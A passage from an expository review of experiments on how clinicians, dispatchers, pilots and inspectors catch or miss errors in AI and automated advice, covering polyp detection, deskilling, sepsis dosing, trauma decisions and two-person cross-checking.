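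In *The influence of computer-aided polyp detection systems on reaction time*, Troya, Fitting and colleagues (2022) tested whether detection software changes how quickly viewers react to polyps. Ten novices and 11 experienced endoscopists or endoscopy staff watched 29 short recordings twice, three weeks apart, once with the software's boxes and once without. Seventeen recordings contained one polyp each. The other 12 contained none, so every box in them was a false alarm.

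The participants' eyes moved less when the boxes were on. The median distance their gaze travelled fell from 249 to 233 centimetres across all recordings, and from 369 to 330 centimetres in those without a polyp. Troya and colleagues suggest that participants kept their gaze more focused while they waited for a box to appear. This saves effort but increases the risk of missing a polyp that the software doesn't mark.

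Participants found a median of 16 of the 17 polyps both with and without the boxes, so they had little room to improve. The experiment was not designed to test what happens when the software misses a polyp that a person could have found.

The boxes did not make participants faster either. The software marked a polyp after a median of 1.2 seconds, while participants reacted after 3.0 seconds without it and 2.9 seconds with it. Troya and colleagues think participants may have used the time saved to check whether each box was right. If so, their checks were far from perfect, because the median number of times they mistook normal tissue for a polyp rose from four to six with the software.

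Four of the five polyps that the software took longest to mark were also among the five that participants took longest to find unaided. This overlap makes it harder for people to compensate for the software, because it may miss the same polyps that they are likely to miss.

Endoscopists may look around less during a live procedure than when watching a recording, because they also have to steer the camera. To study this, *Eye-tracking dataset of endoscopist-AI teaming during colonoscopy* adds 80 video segments from live procedures to recordings of people watching videos.

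### What happens when the software is off

A doctor used to the detection software's boxes might keep scanning less when they are missing. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published a study of this possibility at four Polish centres that had begun using such software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies performed without it in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, 19 experienced endoscopists found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent) before and 145 of 648 (22.4 percent) after.

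According to Scimex, a comment published with the study called it the first real-world clinical evidence of deskilling, or loss of skill. Marcin Romańczyk, one of the researchers, told Fortune (2025) that he suspected overreliance on AI was part of the reason. HMP Global Learning Network reports that he and his colleagues wrote more cautiously in their paper that continuous exposure to AI "might reduce" detection when AI isn't used.

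The caution is justified, because comparing two periods can't isolate the software's effect. The patients may have differed, or something else may have changed at the centres. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the patients' age and sex, but they could adjust only for what they had recorded. They also did not track the doctors' eyes, so they could not tell whether the doctors had scanned less, withdrawn the camera faster or changed in some other way.

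In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no such decline in a Norwegian trial. Thirteen endoscopists performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases, first without the software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of patients in whom the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

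| Endoscopists | Before the software | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Their apparent gain after it was removed almost disappeared when Pedersen and colleagues accounted for which doctor had performed each colonoscopy. The three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start performed only 56 of the group's 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, which raised the average. None of the changes was statistically significant for the experienced doctors.

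Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors performed their unaided colonoscopies during a period when they were using the software for other patients, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once the aid is gone. They also mention the reduced eye movements in the experiment by Troya and colleagues as a possible explanation for the Polish result. This is plausible, but the people in that experiment had the software's boxes on the screen, and the Polish result comes from colonoscopies done without them.

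The Norwegian trial can't rule out a modest loss of skill either. For the experienced doctors, the odds of finding a polyp after the software's removal could have been anywhere from 24 percent lower to 12 percent higher than before its introduction. In Poland, the adjusted odds fell by 31 percent, with a range of 11 to 47 percent, so the two ranges overlap. The studies also counted different things, since small adenomas would not have counted in Norway.

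A third study, by Okumura and colleagues, followed endoscopists for three years after detection software arrived and found that their detection rates did not fall when they worked without it. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, called this a reassuring signal. Pedersen and colleagues point out that doctors naturally improve over that time, which could hide a loss caused by the software. According to their summary, doctors who already found many adenomas improved faster on procedures without the software, while those who found few showed no significant change.

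## Studies of emergency clinicians given right and wrong advice

Unlike the novices in most of the earlier experiments, an intensive-care doctor can examine the patient, knows from practice which doses are plausible, and often reaches a decision before an aid gives any advice. These advantages should make wrong advice easier to catch. Several research groups have tested this with doctors who treat severe infections and injuries and with staff who answer emergency calls.

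### Sepsis doses in a simulated ward

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which blood pressure can fall so low that the organs no longer get enough blood. Doctors raise the pressure with fluids given through a vein and with vasopressors, drugs that tighten the blood vessels. Far too much or too little of either can kill the patient, but nobody knows the best dose for a particular person.

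*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) studied 38 intensive-care doctors in a simulated ward at Imperial College London. The ward had a mannequin they could examine, a monitor, a paper chart, a handover note and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor assessed six patients with sepsis and set hourly doses of fluid and a vasopressor for each one. After the doctor had set a patient's doses, a large screen displayed an AI's recommended doses with four kinds of explanation. The doctor could then change the prescription or ask for a senior colleague's opinion, and had to say whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

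The researchers wrote the recommendations themselves instead of using a real AI, so that each doctor received four safe ones and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one. The unsafe doses were extremely high or low. In one case, the simulated AI recommended a dramatic increase in vasopressor for a patient with infected, leaking heart valves and raised blood pressure.

The doctors stopped 83 percent of the unsafe recommendations and 29 percent of the safe ones. The paper's summary gives 92 percent for unsafe advice, but that figure includes cases in which the doctor let the advice through and asked for a senior opinion. The 29 percent for safe advice excludes such cases, so it is not comparable with the 92 percent. Doctors asked for a senior opinion after 36 percent of the safe recommendations, so they stopped or referred at least that share.

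Counting every request for help as a catch is also generous. Before they saw any advice, the doctors already wanted a senior opinion in 40 percent of cases. Going by the percentages, they let 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations through and asked for help with 7 of those 13. At the 40 percent rate, they would have asked for help with about 5 anyway. A request doesn't show that the first doctor suspected an error, though a senior colleague might well have caught it.

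The share of safe advice that doctors stopped would matter more with an aid that gave unsafe advice less often. A third of the advice in the experiment was unsafe. If only 5 percent were unsafe, and doctors stopped each kind at the same rates as in the experiment, they would stop nearly seven safe recommendations for every unsafe one. The harm would depend on the doses they gave instead. Doctors with identical information prescribed very different doses, and there is no agreed right answer, so many who stopped safe advice may have had an equally good plan of their own.

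Doctors also changed the doses they had planned in 46 percent of cases after seeing the AI's advice. The vasopressor dose shifted by an average of 0.08 micrograms per kilogram per minute after unsafe advice, compared with 0.01 after safe advice. The unsafe doses were much further from what doctors had planned, so moving even a small fraction of the way towards them meant a large change in dose. As a fraction of the distance to the AI's dose, the shift did not differ significantly between safe and unsafe advice. The doctors most influenced by unsafe advice tended to ask for a second opinion.

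Doctors with less than five years' experience in intensive care stopped unsafe advice about as often as their seniors, but they asked for a second opinion 70 percent of the time, compared with 28 percent for the seniors. Asking for one could be a useful safeguard where a senior doctor is always within reach, but it offers little protection at night in a ward where nobody is free to come.

### Where the doctors looked

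All 38 doctors wore eye-tracking glasses, which produced usable data for 19 of them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) report in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* that these 19 doctors fixated on the AI's screen an average of 962 times per case when the advice was unsafe and 704 times when it was safe. They evidently noticed something odd, but nearly all the additional fixations were on the recommendation itself. Each explanation received an average of 94 fixations with unsafe advice and 75 with safe advice, a difference that could be due to chance.

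The doctors also did not look significantly more at the chart, the monitor or the patient after unsafe advice than after safe advice. Festor and colleagues found no outward sign that the doctors were trying to work out why the advice might be wrong.

The result on explanations is weak evidence about explanations in general. Nagendran and colleagues acknowledge that 19 doctors were too few to detect a modest difference. They also showed the same explanations with the safe and unsafe doses for a given patient, so the explanations had no clue that appeared only when the advice was wrong. A display that revealed a faulty step in the AI's reasoning might have drawn more attention.

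There was no correlation between how useful the doctors rated a type of explanation and how often they looked at it. A hospital that asks its staff whether an AI's explanations help them check its advice may therefore get a misleading answer.

### Comparing advice with a judgement already formed

Checking the AI's advice requires evidence from outside the AI, but not necessarily a fresh look at the patient. Each doctor had examined the patient, the chart and the monitor and chosen a dose before the AI gave any advice. Comparing the AI's dose with their own is therefore a check, even though they do it from memory. It is also very quick, because they have already assessed the patient and chosen a dose.

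Checking advice against an earlier examination has weaknesses that a fresh look would avoid. The findings may be out of date, since a real patient's blood pressure can drop between the examination and the advice. They also cover only what the doctor thought to look at the first time. Most importantly, a mismatch shows that the doctor and the aid disagree, but not which of them is wrong. To find out, the doctor usually has to return to the patient, and the eye tracker recorded little sign that doctors did so.

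When the AI recommends an extreme dose, doctors can stop it just because it differs so much from their own estimate. Suppose doctors' estimates form a bell curve around the best dose, and each doctor stops any advice more than one standard deviation from their own estimate. The table shows how often doctors would stop the advice without looking at the patient again.

| Distance of the AI's dose from the best dose | Doctors who stop it |
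|---|---|
| None | 32% |
| 1 standard deviation | 52% |
| 2 standard deviations | 84% |
| 3 standard deviations | 98% |

This simple model produces figures close to the 29 and 83 percent in the simulation, so the doctors could have achieved those results by comparison alone. It also predicts that nearly half of doctors would accept a moderate error. Among the 19 doctors in the eye-tracking study, fluid doses differed from the group's mean by an average of 217 millilitres an hour, so an AI error of that size would look like an ordinary difference of opinion between doctors.

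Festor and colleagues deliberately made the unsafe doses extreme, and they accept that this may have made doctors appear better at stopping dangerous advice than they would be in practice. The doctors were also under no time pressure and averaged more than five minutes per patient.

### Realistic advice that is often poor

A much larger experiment used the kind of mistakes a working system makes. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) began with an AI system that finds the 100 most similar cases in past records, compares the death rates for up to twelve combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment, and recommends the combination with the lowest rate.

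The researchers first tested the system on the records of 6,928 patients. Overall, its recommendations were associated with better outcomes than the treatments the patients' clinicians had chosen. The advantage was significantly smaller, and may have disappeared, in patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and in those for whom the plausible treatments differed widely. Doctors would most want help with these patients. A doctor who used the system's average performance to decide whether to check its advice would therefore check too little in complex cases.

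Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 American critical-care doctors written descriptions of complex cases, with 14 to 16 possible treatments for each. Five specialists had rated every treatment without seeing the AI's advice, and a choice counted as optimal if it had the highest rating. One group saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three options to consider, and the third saw one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice.

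| Advice | Optimal choices if doctors always followed it | Optimal choices doctors made |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 31.8% | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 31.2% | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 43.2% | 42.9% |

Doctors who saw one recommendation did far better than they would have by always following it. Doctors without any advice also did far better than that, so the result doesn't show that the advice helped. The relevant difference, between 56.3 and 47.1 percent, was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. The experiment does provide fairly good evidence that doctors given poor advice can still perform better than they would by following it.

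The advice still affected doctors' choices. Doctors who saw one recommendation chose exactly that treatment 26.8 percent of the time, while doctors without advice would have matched it 8.0 percent of the time. This increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Doctors given poor advice were also more likely to choose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same amount of fluid with a different level of vasopressor (38.8 percent of cases, compared with 25.5 percent without advice). Doctors given good advice chose these neighbouring treatments less often than doctors without advice.

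Sivaraman and colleagues call this advice adaptation. They think an unexpected recommendation led doctors to reconsider the case and then move partway towards the advice. When the advice was poor, treatments close to it were much more likely to be optimal than those further away. However, this may largely reflect which treatments the specialists had rated highest, so it isn't good evidence that moving towards poor advice improves a decision.

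Commission errors, in which a person follows wrong advice, are also harder to identify when doctors adapt the advice. A doctor who accepts the recommended fluid dose but changes the vasopressor has partly followed the advice. Researchers who record only whether people followed the advice would miss both the doctor's correction and any influence the advice still had.

It is uncertain how the doctors recognised poor advice. Of the 158 who left comments, seven wrote that the AI had made them think harder or look at the case again, and five of these had seen the single recommendation. One felt that "someone else was watching over me judging my decision". The researchers did not record what anyone reread. The doctors had no deadline and typically spent a little under two minutes on each case.

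### Trauma decisions against the clock

When a badly injured child arrives in an emergency department, the team has to decide within minutes whether the child needs blood or brain surgery. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, simulated these decisions online with 35 surgeons, doctors and other clinicians from six American hospital systems. They wrote 12 cases from real patients' records, choosing ones in which the right decision was hard to make.

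Participants heard a recorded report from the ambulance crew, followed by the findings of an examination. The recording lasted about a minute and a half, and participants had to decide about both treatments no later than 30 seconds after it ended. The researchers excluded one person who had technical problems and analysed 816 decisions by the other 34.

Participants had no aid in three of the cases. In another three, a display collected the findings as they came up in the recording and highlighted abnormal values. In the remaining six, the same display also gave risk estimates and recommendations after the recording ended. A quarter of these recommendations were deliberately wrong.

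The odds of a correct decision were 1.80 times as high with information and recommendations as with no aid (95 percent confidence interval 1.21 to 2.70). With information alone, the odds were 1.26 times as high as with no aid, but the interval (0.79 to 1.98) is compatible with no benefit. The direct comparison between the two displays was also inconclusive, so these results don't establish that the recommendations made the difference.

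The timing of the answers is another reason for doubt, because participants usually answered while the recording was still playing. In the cases with recommendations, they chose an answer before the recommendation appeared in at least 346 of 408 decisions (85 percent). In 134 of these, they moved on to the next case without seeing the recommendation.

The answers participants settled on during the recording were right 64 percent of the time in these cases, compared with 56 percent in the cases with no aid, although no recommendation had yet appeared in either. The 64 percent figure is slightly too high because it leaves out early mistakes that participants corrected after seeing the recommendation, but there were only 16 such corrections.

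Overall accuracy was at least 8 percentage points higher with recommendations than with no aid. Participants who changed their answers after the recommendation appeared account for at most about 3 of those points. The recommendations may also have helped some participants who had not yet answered. The rest of the difference could be due to chance, the information on the display, or participants listening more carefully when they expected a recommendation.

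Wrong recommendations rarely changed correct decisions that participants had already made. Participants saw 71 wrong recommendations and had already chosen the right answer in 31 of those cases. They switched to the wrong answer in only 2 of the 31. With so few decisions, the true rate of switching could be as high as about one in five, but the result fits the view that an early judgement protects people from an aid's errors.

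Making a judgement before seeing the aid's recommendation also kept participants from benefiting when the aid was right. In 66 cases, participants chose a wrong answer and then saw a correct recommendation. They corrected their answer in 15 of these cases and kept the wrong one in 51. The value of forming a judgement first therefore depends on how often the aid is right when the clinician is wrong. With this aid, participants lost more correct decisions by sticking to their first answer than they saved.

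Twelve participants said they had ignored the AI's recommendations, while 18 had taken them into account. One surgeon said they knew how their colleagues were trained but not how the AI was trained. A junior surgeon expected to be "more afraid to go against what the AI says" in a real emergency, and others worried about the legal consequences of disagreeing with it.

A wrongly recorded blood pressure could affect both the recommendation and the findings on the display, so the display is not an independent check on the recommendation. The spoken report from the person examining the patient is a better check. Participants had few concerns about the displayed findings, which they tended to regard as objective, so they might have been slow to notice an error there, though the experiment did not include any such errors.

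### When the advice comes first

In the simulated ward and the trauma experiment, clinicians received the advice after they had formed a judgement or had time to form one. If the advice comes first, they have no judgement of their own to compare it with, and they may interpret the patient's signs in light of it. For example, a racing heart may seem to confirm whatever diagnosis the aid has given.

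The trauma experiment offers slight evidence of this. Participants answered wrongly in 6 of the 12 cases where they had not yet answered when a wrong recommendation appeared, compared with 2 of the 31 where they had already chosen the right answer. However, they may have been undecided because those cases were harder, in which case they would have made more mistakes anyway.

Better evidence comes from a 2026 experiment on skin conditions, led by Orson Xu and described in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*. Nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, made diagnoses with an AI that explained its answers. The doctors' accuracy held steady when the AI was wrong, even when its explanation was persuasive. Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. But the doctors also deferred more when they saw the AI's answer before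 forming their own judgement, especially if a language model had written an explanation.

Seeing the AI's advice first could affect emergency clinicians more than doctors diagnosing skin conditions. Skin diagnosis is rarely urgent, and a doctor who doubts the AI can look at the skin again, while an emergency clinician may not have time for a second look. The luggage-screening experiments also suggest that the effect is larger under time pressure, because late advice reduced the harm from a short deadline.

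Wrong AI advice can impair people's judgment even when the evidence is shown beside it. Ohio State News' *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* reports a study in which participants monitored patients remotely and judged how likely each was to need urgent care. Accurate AI predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60 percent, but the most inaccurate ones made it more than 100 percent worse, even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction. The share of correct answers can't fall by more than 100 percent, so the researchers must have used another measure, and these figures are not comparable with those from the other studies. The result also doesn't show whether participants overlooked the contrary evidence or saw it and deferred to the AI.

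The main argument for giving advice first is speed. Mastrianni and colleagues cite an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which people under time pressure answered faster, and about as accurately, when advice came before their own decision. Those participants were not medical experts. Mastrianni and colleagues also point out that if patients are dying because teams decide too slowly, an aid has to give its advice before the team has decided. At that point, the aid has less information, so its advice is more likely to be wrong, and clinicians have the least to compare it with.

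### Alerts to emergency dispatchers

A dispatcher who answers an emergency call can't see the patient and has to learn about the situation from the caller. This is especially hard in a cardiac arrest, when the heart has stopped pumping and somebody needs to start chest compressions immediately. The caller may be panicking and may mistake the patient's last gasps for breathing.

In Copenhagen, Blomberg and colleagues tested software that analysed speech in emergency calls and alerted dispatchers to suspected cardiac arrests (*Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest During Calls to Emergency Medical Services*, 2021). The software is much older than today's language models, but the trial is still useful because it involved real emergencies.

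The software detected 85 percent of confirmed cardiac arrests, while dispatchers working without alerts recognised 77.5 percent, so it seemed likely to help. It flagged 5,242 of about 169,000 calls, and the researchers showed dispatchers the alert for a randomly chosen half of these. Only about one in eight flagged calls was a confirmed cardiac arrest.

Dispatchers who saw the alerts recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1 percent), compared with 304 of 336 (90.5 percent) among dispatchers who did not. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a slight decrease in recognition to an increase of nearly 7 percentage points.

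The effect was small partly because the software mostly flagged arrests that dispatchers recognised anyway. Even without the alerts, dispatchers missed fewer than one in ten of them.

In the remaining 22 arrests, the dispatcher saw an alert and still did not recognise the problem. Since seven out of eight alerts were false, dispatchers had good reason to question the caller further before accepting one. But chest compressions seldom seriously injure someone who doesn't need them, while a person in cardiac arrest is likely to die without them. Under the rule for a single check, it could therefore be right to act on an alert that is probably false. A dispatcher could tell the caller to start compressions immediately and stop if the patient responds.

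### Wrong advice from a language model

In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Qazi and colleagues tested what happens when a chatbot gives doctors a fluent but wrong argument for a diagnosis (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*). They recruited 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate a model's output critically.

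The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o as well as conventional medical resources. Half received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. According to the trial's registration, *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning* (ClinicalTrials.Veeva), the errors were meant to be subtle but recognisable to a trained doctor. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70 percent of participants in both groups consulted the advice.

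Doctors given the unaltered advice scored 84.9 percent for the quality of their diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3 percent for doctors whose advice contained errors. The first group's top diagnosis was correct in 90.5 percent of cases, compared with 76.1 percent for the second group. The second group had correct advice for three of its cases. If they did as well on those as the first group, their top diagnosis was correct in only about 62 percent of the cases with wrong advice.

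Qazi and colleagues attribute the difference to automation bias. Laura Zwaan, who studies diagnostic errors, and her colleagues disagree, arguing that the trial may show only the ordinary effect of wrong information. A doctor who reads a false laboratory result or hears a wrong diagnosis from a trusted colleague is also more likely to make a mistake, but that would not be called automation bias.

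The trial can't settle this, because no group received the same wrong suggestions from a colleague or a textbook. It also measured the quality of the doctors' answers, not what they looked up. A doctor who searched thoroughly, weighed the chatbot's argument and found it convincing would not show automation bias, but would score as badly as one who copied the answer.

Even if the objection is right, wrong advice still led many of the doctors to the wrong diagnosis, although they had other resources and plenty of time, about twelve minutes per case. If the errors were as recognisable as the researchers intended, the trial also meets Jovchevski and colleagues' condition that an expert could reasonably have found the contradiction.

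The dispute over why wrong advice misleads doctors matters more for choosing a remedy. If doctors skip the search because the advice comes from an AI, training or a redesigned display might restore it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with 72 doctors, tested a remedy of this kind. If wrong information misleads doctors whatever its source, more accurate advice or a second source of evidence may be the better remedy.

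The trust game by Klingbeil and colleagues suggests that the source of advice can matter. In a similar experiment with doctors, researchers could give everyone the same wrong diagnosis, vary only whether it appeared to come from a chatbot or a colleague, and record which evidence the doctors consulted afterwards.

Zwaan also objects to judging language models only by the errors they introduce. *Human-AI Dyads Need New Evaluation Models* summarises a 2026 essay in which she and Adam Rodman argue that these models behave more like thinking partners than calculators. They think researchers should ask whether a doctor and a model together reason better than a doctor alone. The trial in Pakistan did not test this because every doctor had access to AI advice. It compared good advice with advice that was wrong half the time, a much higher error rate than a hospital would knowingly accept.

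An older trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), compared doctors with and without access to a language model. Access did not significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although the model working alone scored higher than they did. The doctors could have gained more by adopting the model's better answers. Making them more suspicious of the model would have helped only if they could still recognise when it was right.

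## Whether a second person improves the check

An intensive-care doctor who doubts an AI's dose can ask a senior colleague, and a pilot usually has a colleague in the next seat. Watson and Sides, in *Check Mate*, point out that high-hazard industries trust two-person checks despite a lack of supporting evidence. How much the second person adds depends largely on whether both people miss the same errors.

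### How much two checks can catch

Suppose two people would each miss 40 percent of an aid's wrong advice. If their misses are unrelated, both miss the same error 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 percent, of the time. If they always miss the same errors, the pair still misses 40 percent. Between these extremes, the share that both miss is

*m*² + *r* × *m* × (1 − *m*)

where *m* is the share each person misses and *r* is the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide. With a correlation of 0.5, the pair misses 28 percent.

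Two people can miss the same errors even if they never speak, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose each person misses 10 percent of the easy errors and 70 percent of the hard ones, and half the errors are hard. Each person then misses 40 percent of all errors, and both miss 25 percent. If every error had the same 40 percent chance of being missed, both would miss 16 percent.

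Two people who work together have further reasons to miss the same errors. A faulty sensor or a badly placed number on a shared display misleads both of them. If they have had the same good experience with the aid, they probably trust it to a similar degree. Each may also leave the checking to the other.

Even an independent second check saves less time than the first. In the control-room example, where the aid is wrong 2 percent of the time and a wrong diagnosis wastes 600 seconds, one person's check saves an average of 7.2 seconds. A second person can catch only what the first one missed, which saves another 2.9 seconds. This clearly helps if the colleague checks at the same time, but not if the operator has to wait more than 2.9 seconds for the colleague's answer.

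The pair also needs a rule for disagreements, because a second person can also reject correct advice. The table assumes that each person misses 40 percent of wrong advice and rejects 5 percent of correct advice, independently of the other. The last column also assumes that the aid is wrong 5 percent of the time, and that people always find the right answer after rejecting wrong advice and always go wrong after rejecting correct advice.

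| Who can stop the advice | Wrong advice followed | Correct advice rejected | Overall error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person working alone | 40% | 5% | 6.8% |
| Either of two people | 16% | 9.8% | 10.1% |
| Two people, only if both object | 64% | 0.3% | 3.4% |

Letting either person stop the advice makes sense when wrong advice could do irreversible harm and a pause would do little. But if the aid is good and rejecting correct advice is as harmful as following wrong advice, this rule can make the pair perform worse than one person.

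### Single operators and two-person crews

In *Automation*, a report to NASA on research with Kathleen Mosier, Skitka compared 48 students working alone with 48 two-person crews in a simple flight simulation. The pilot steered, reported when the aircraft passed points on a map, and pressed a button when a gauge entered its red zone. An aid announced these events and told the pilot what to do, but it missed six and gave six wrong instructions. All participants knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges were always right. Co-pilots shared the monitoring but also had 75 multiplication problems to work on, which stood in for a real co-pilot's other duties.

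On average, participants made 1.85 omission errors and 3.25 commission errors out of a possible six of each. Crews did not do significantly better than individuals. Skitka doesn't give separate averages for the two groups, but the spread of the scores implies that the averages differed by less than about 0.8 errors of either kind. If crew members had checked independently, and every warning had reached the pilot in time, crews would have made about 1.4 fewer errors of each kind. The second person may therefore have helped slightly, but much less than an independent checker would have.

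The reason is unclear because the experiment did not record where the co-pilots looked. Some may have been busy with multiplication, and others may have noticed an error too late, because a gauge returned to normal after ten seconds. A companion study at NASA's Ames Research Center found that trained pilots in two-person crews made the same kinds of error, but it had no matching group of pilots who flew alone.

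### When partners share the checking

*Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation* (Cymek, Jahn and Manzey, 2016) reports a later experiment in which 36 people ran a simulated chemical plant while the computer recorded each person's checks. They did mental arithmetic and exchanged coolant while an automated system reported the state of a series of reaction chambers. To check a report fully, participants had to open two readings. Some worked alone. Others shared the checking with a partner behind a partition, whom they could not talk to, and knew that only the team's result would count.

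Participants working alone fully checked an average of 112 of the 144 reports, while those with a partner checked 85. In the pairs, at least one partner checked 125 reports, which was not significantly more than the 112 checked by participants working alone. Cymek and colleagues conclude that people's reduced effort when working with a partner can cancel the benefit of a second person.

The pairs left about 19 reports unchecked, compared with 32 for a person alone, but the true effect of having a partner could be anywhere from about 6 fewer reports checked to about 31 more. The pairs' advantage was clearest at the start and nearly vanished later, as people working alone checked more and people with a partner checked less. The automation never failed, so the experiment doesn't show whether the pairs would have caught more errors.

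Psychologists call this loss of effort social loafing. One explanation is that people put less effort into a shared task when they expect their own effort to matter less, and a second check seems pointless if one careful person is enough. Skitka cites an experiment in which people trying to spot brief flashes of light made more than twice as many errors in groups of three as they did alone.

Two people who each check much less carefully than one person working alone can still catch as many errors between them, provided their misses are unrelated. If one person alone catches 60 percent of errors, each member of a pair needs to catch only about 37 percent for the pair to do equally well.

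*Redundant Automation Monitoring* (Cymek, 2018) reports two experiments in which the automation did fail. People who shared the checking found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone, and pairs together did no better than one person. If partners' misses were independent, a 25 percent drop would cancel the benefit of a second checker only if a person working alone caught at least about 89 percent of failures. Either people working alone caught that many, or partners tended to miss the same failures.

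Other participants in these experiments expected feedback on their own performance. Individually, they checked about as well as people working alone, and as pairs they did better than one person. This suggests that loafing in pairs depends on whether anyone can see who did the checking.

### Inspecting circuit boards after a robot

A person can also be the second checker after a machine. *Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) analysed data from 42 students who searched 320 pictures of circuit boards for cracks, scratches and soldering faults. The pictures were blurred, and students used the mouse to bring one small area at a time into focus. One group worked alone. The other received pictures with red marks where a robot arm had supposedly found defects, although the robot only appeared to inspect the boards. The marks were correct for all 72 defects in the first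 three-quarters of the experiment, but 5 of the last 24 defects had no mark.

Participants with the robot found an average of 3.3 of these five defects, compared with 4.2 for participants working alone. Both groups uncovered about nine-tenths of each picture and, towards the end, spent about 11 seconds on each one. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch suggest that participants with the robot kept searching but paid less attention to what they uncovered, which would be another case of looking without seeing.

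The evidence for a loss of attention is moderate. The difference is statistically significant only in a one-sided test, which checks for a decline but not an improvement. Factors other than social loafing could also explain the difference. The red marks may have drawn participants' eyes to the defects already marked. Participants with the robot also had little reason to expect an unmarked defect after 240 pictures without one, while those working alone had been finding defects throughout.

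The robot still helped. In the last quarter, it correctly marked 19 of the 24 defects and its partners found another 3.3, for a total of about 22 if the partners left the correct marks in place. People working alone found about 19. The partners missed roughly one defect because their attention lapsed, but the robot caught several that people alone would have missed. However, the researchers chose how accurate the robot would be, and a less accurate one could have left the teams finding fewer defects than people working alone.

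People don't always slack off when working with a machine. In an earlier experiment, participants filled gift bags as quickly with a robot partner as alone, though they tended to report less effort. In a series of experiments on teams of people and AI, *Idle Minds* also found that the effect on loafing varied.

### A colleague who argues for the wrong dose

A colleague can also talk someone out of a correct decision. Festor and colleagues ran a small test of this in their intensive-care simulation. After each doctor had decided whether to stop one of the AI's unsafe doses, the researcher playing the nurse followed a script and tried up to three times to change the doctor's mind.

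Of the 38 doctors, 36 kept to their decision. The other two, both junior, first decided to stop an unsafe dose but then let it through. With so few doctors, the true rate of such reversals could be as high as about 18 percent. At the overall rate of accepting unsafe doses, about six of the 38 would have accepted the dose at first. If the nurse argued with them too, none of them changed their mind, so the nurse's only effect was to make two decisions worse.

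This doesn't show that nurses make decisions worse, because the nurse in the simulation followed a script and had no new evidence. A real nurse might have noticed that the patient's blood pressure had fallen since the doctor's examination. The pressure in some teams is probably stronger than in the simulation, since a doctor may find it easier to resist a nurse they have just met than a senior colleague, especially when the dose is less extreme.

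### Dividing the work within a crew

Airline crews avoid some duplication by giving the two pilots different jobs. The pilot flying operates the controls, while the pilot monitoring watches the flight path and the other pilot's actions and speaks up if something is wrong. Similarly, in a team with an AI aid, one person could carry out the recommended step while another compares the recommendation with the instruments or the patient. Each check would then be one person's responsibility, so people would be less likely to put in less effort because they expect someone else to do it.

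A monitor prevents an error only if they notice it, mention it, and their colleague acts on the warning. If the monitor notices 60 percent of errors, mentions 80 percent of those, and the colleague acts on 80 percent of the warnings, the monitor prevents only about 38 percent of the errors. Monitors who are junior to their colleague may be less likely to speak up or to have their warnings acted on. Most serious events in commercial aviation between 2000 and 2020 occurred with the captain flying and the co-pilot monitoring, although this could also be because captains take the controls when conditions are difficult.

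Talking also takes attention away from the instruments. In 107 airline incident reports about distraction, 68 crews said that communication had distracted them, most often a discussion between the pilots or with a flight attendant. Most of these discussions were about the flight, but many could have waited.

Teammates may need to talk less if they can see where their partner is looking. Nine pairs of students at the University of Virginia worked together from separate screens to supervise up to 16 simulated search-and-rescue drones. They searched the video for targets, rerouted drones, fixed fuel leaks and answered messages. Their average score was 10,786 points without shared gaze, 11,722 when a dot marked where the partner was looking, and 12,130 when a trail also showed where the partner had recently looked. Only the difference between the trail and no shared gaze was statistically significant.

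Only one partner had to deal with each event, so shared gaze may have helped by preventing both from doing the same work. That could be a disadvantage when a team checks an aid, because an operator who sees a colleague looking at the tank level may skip it, assuming the colleague has understood it. The pairs received no wrong advice, so the experiment doesn't show whether this happens.

### When two machine sources disagree

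An operator whose two machine sources disagree has to decide which one to believe, much as they would with two colleagues. In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, *Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Andersson and Othman (2026) tested this with 33 people. Each worked alone and watched simulated video from a driverless ground vehicle and from a drone that flew about ten seconds ahead of it.

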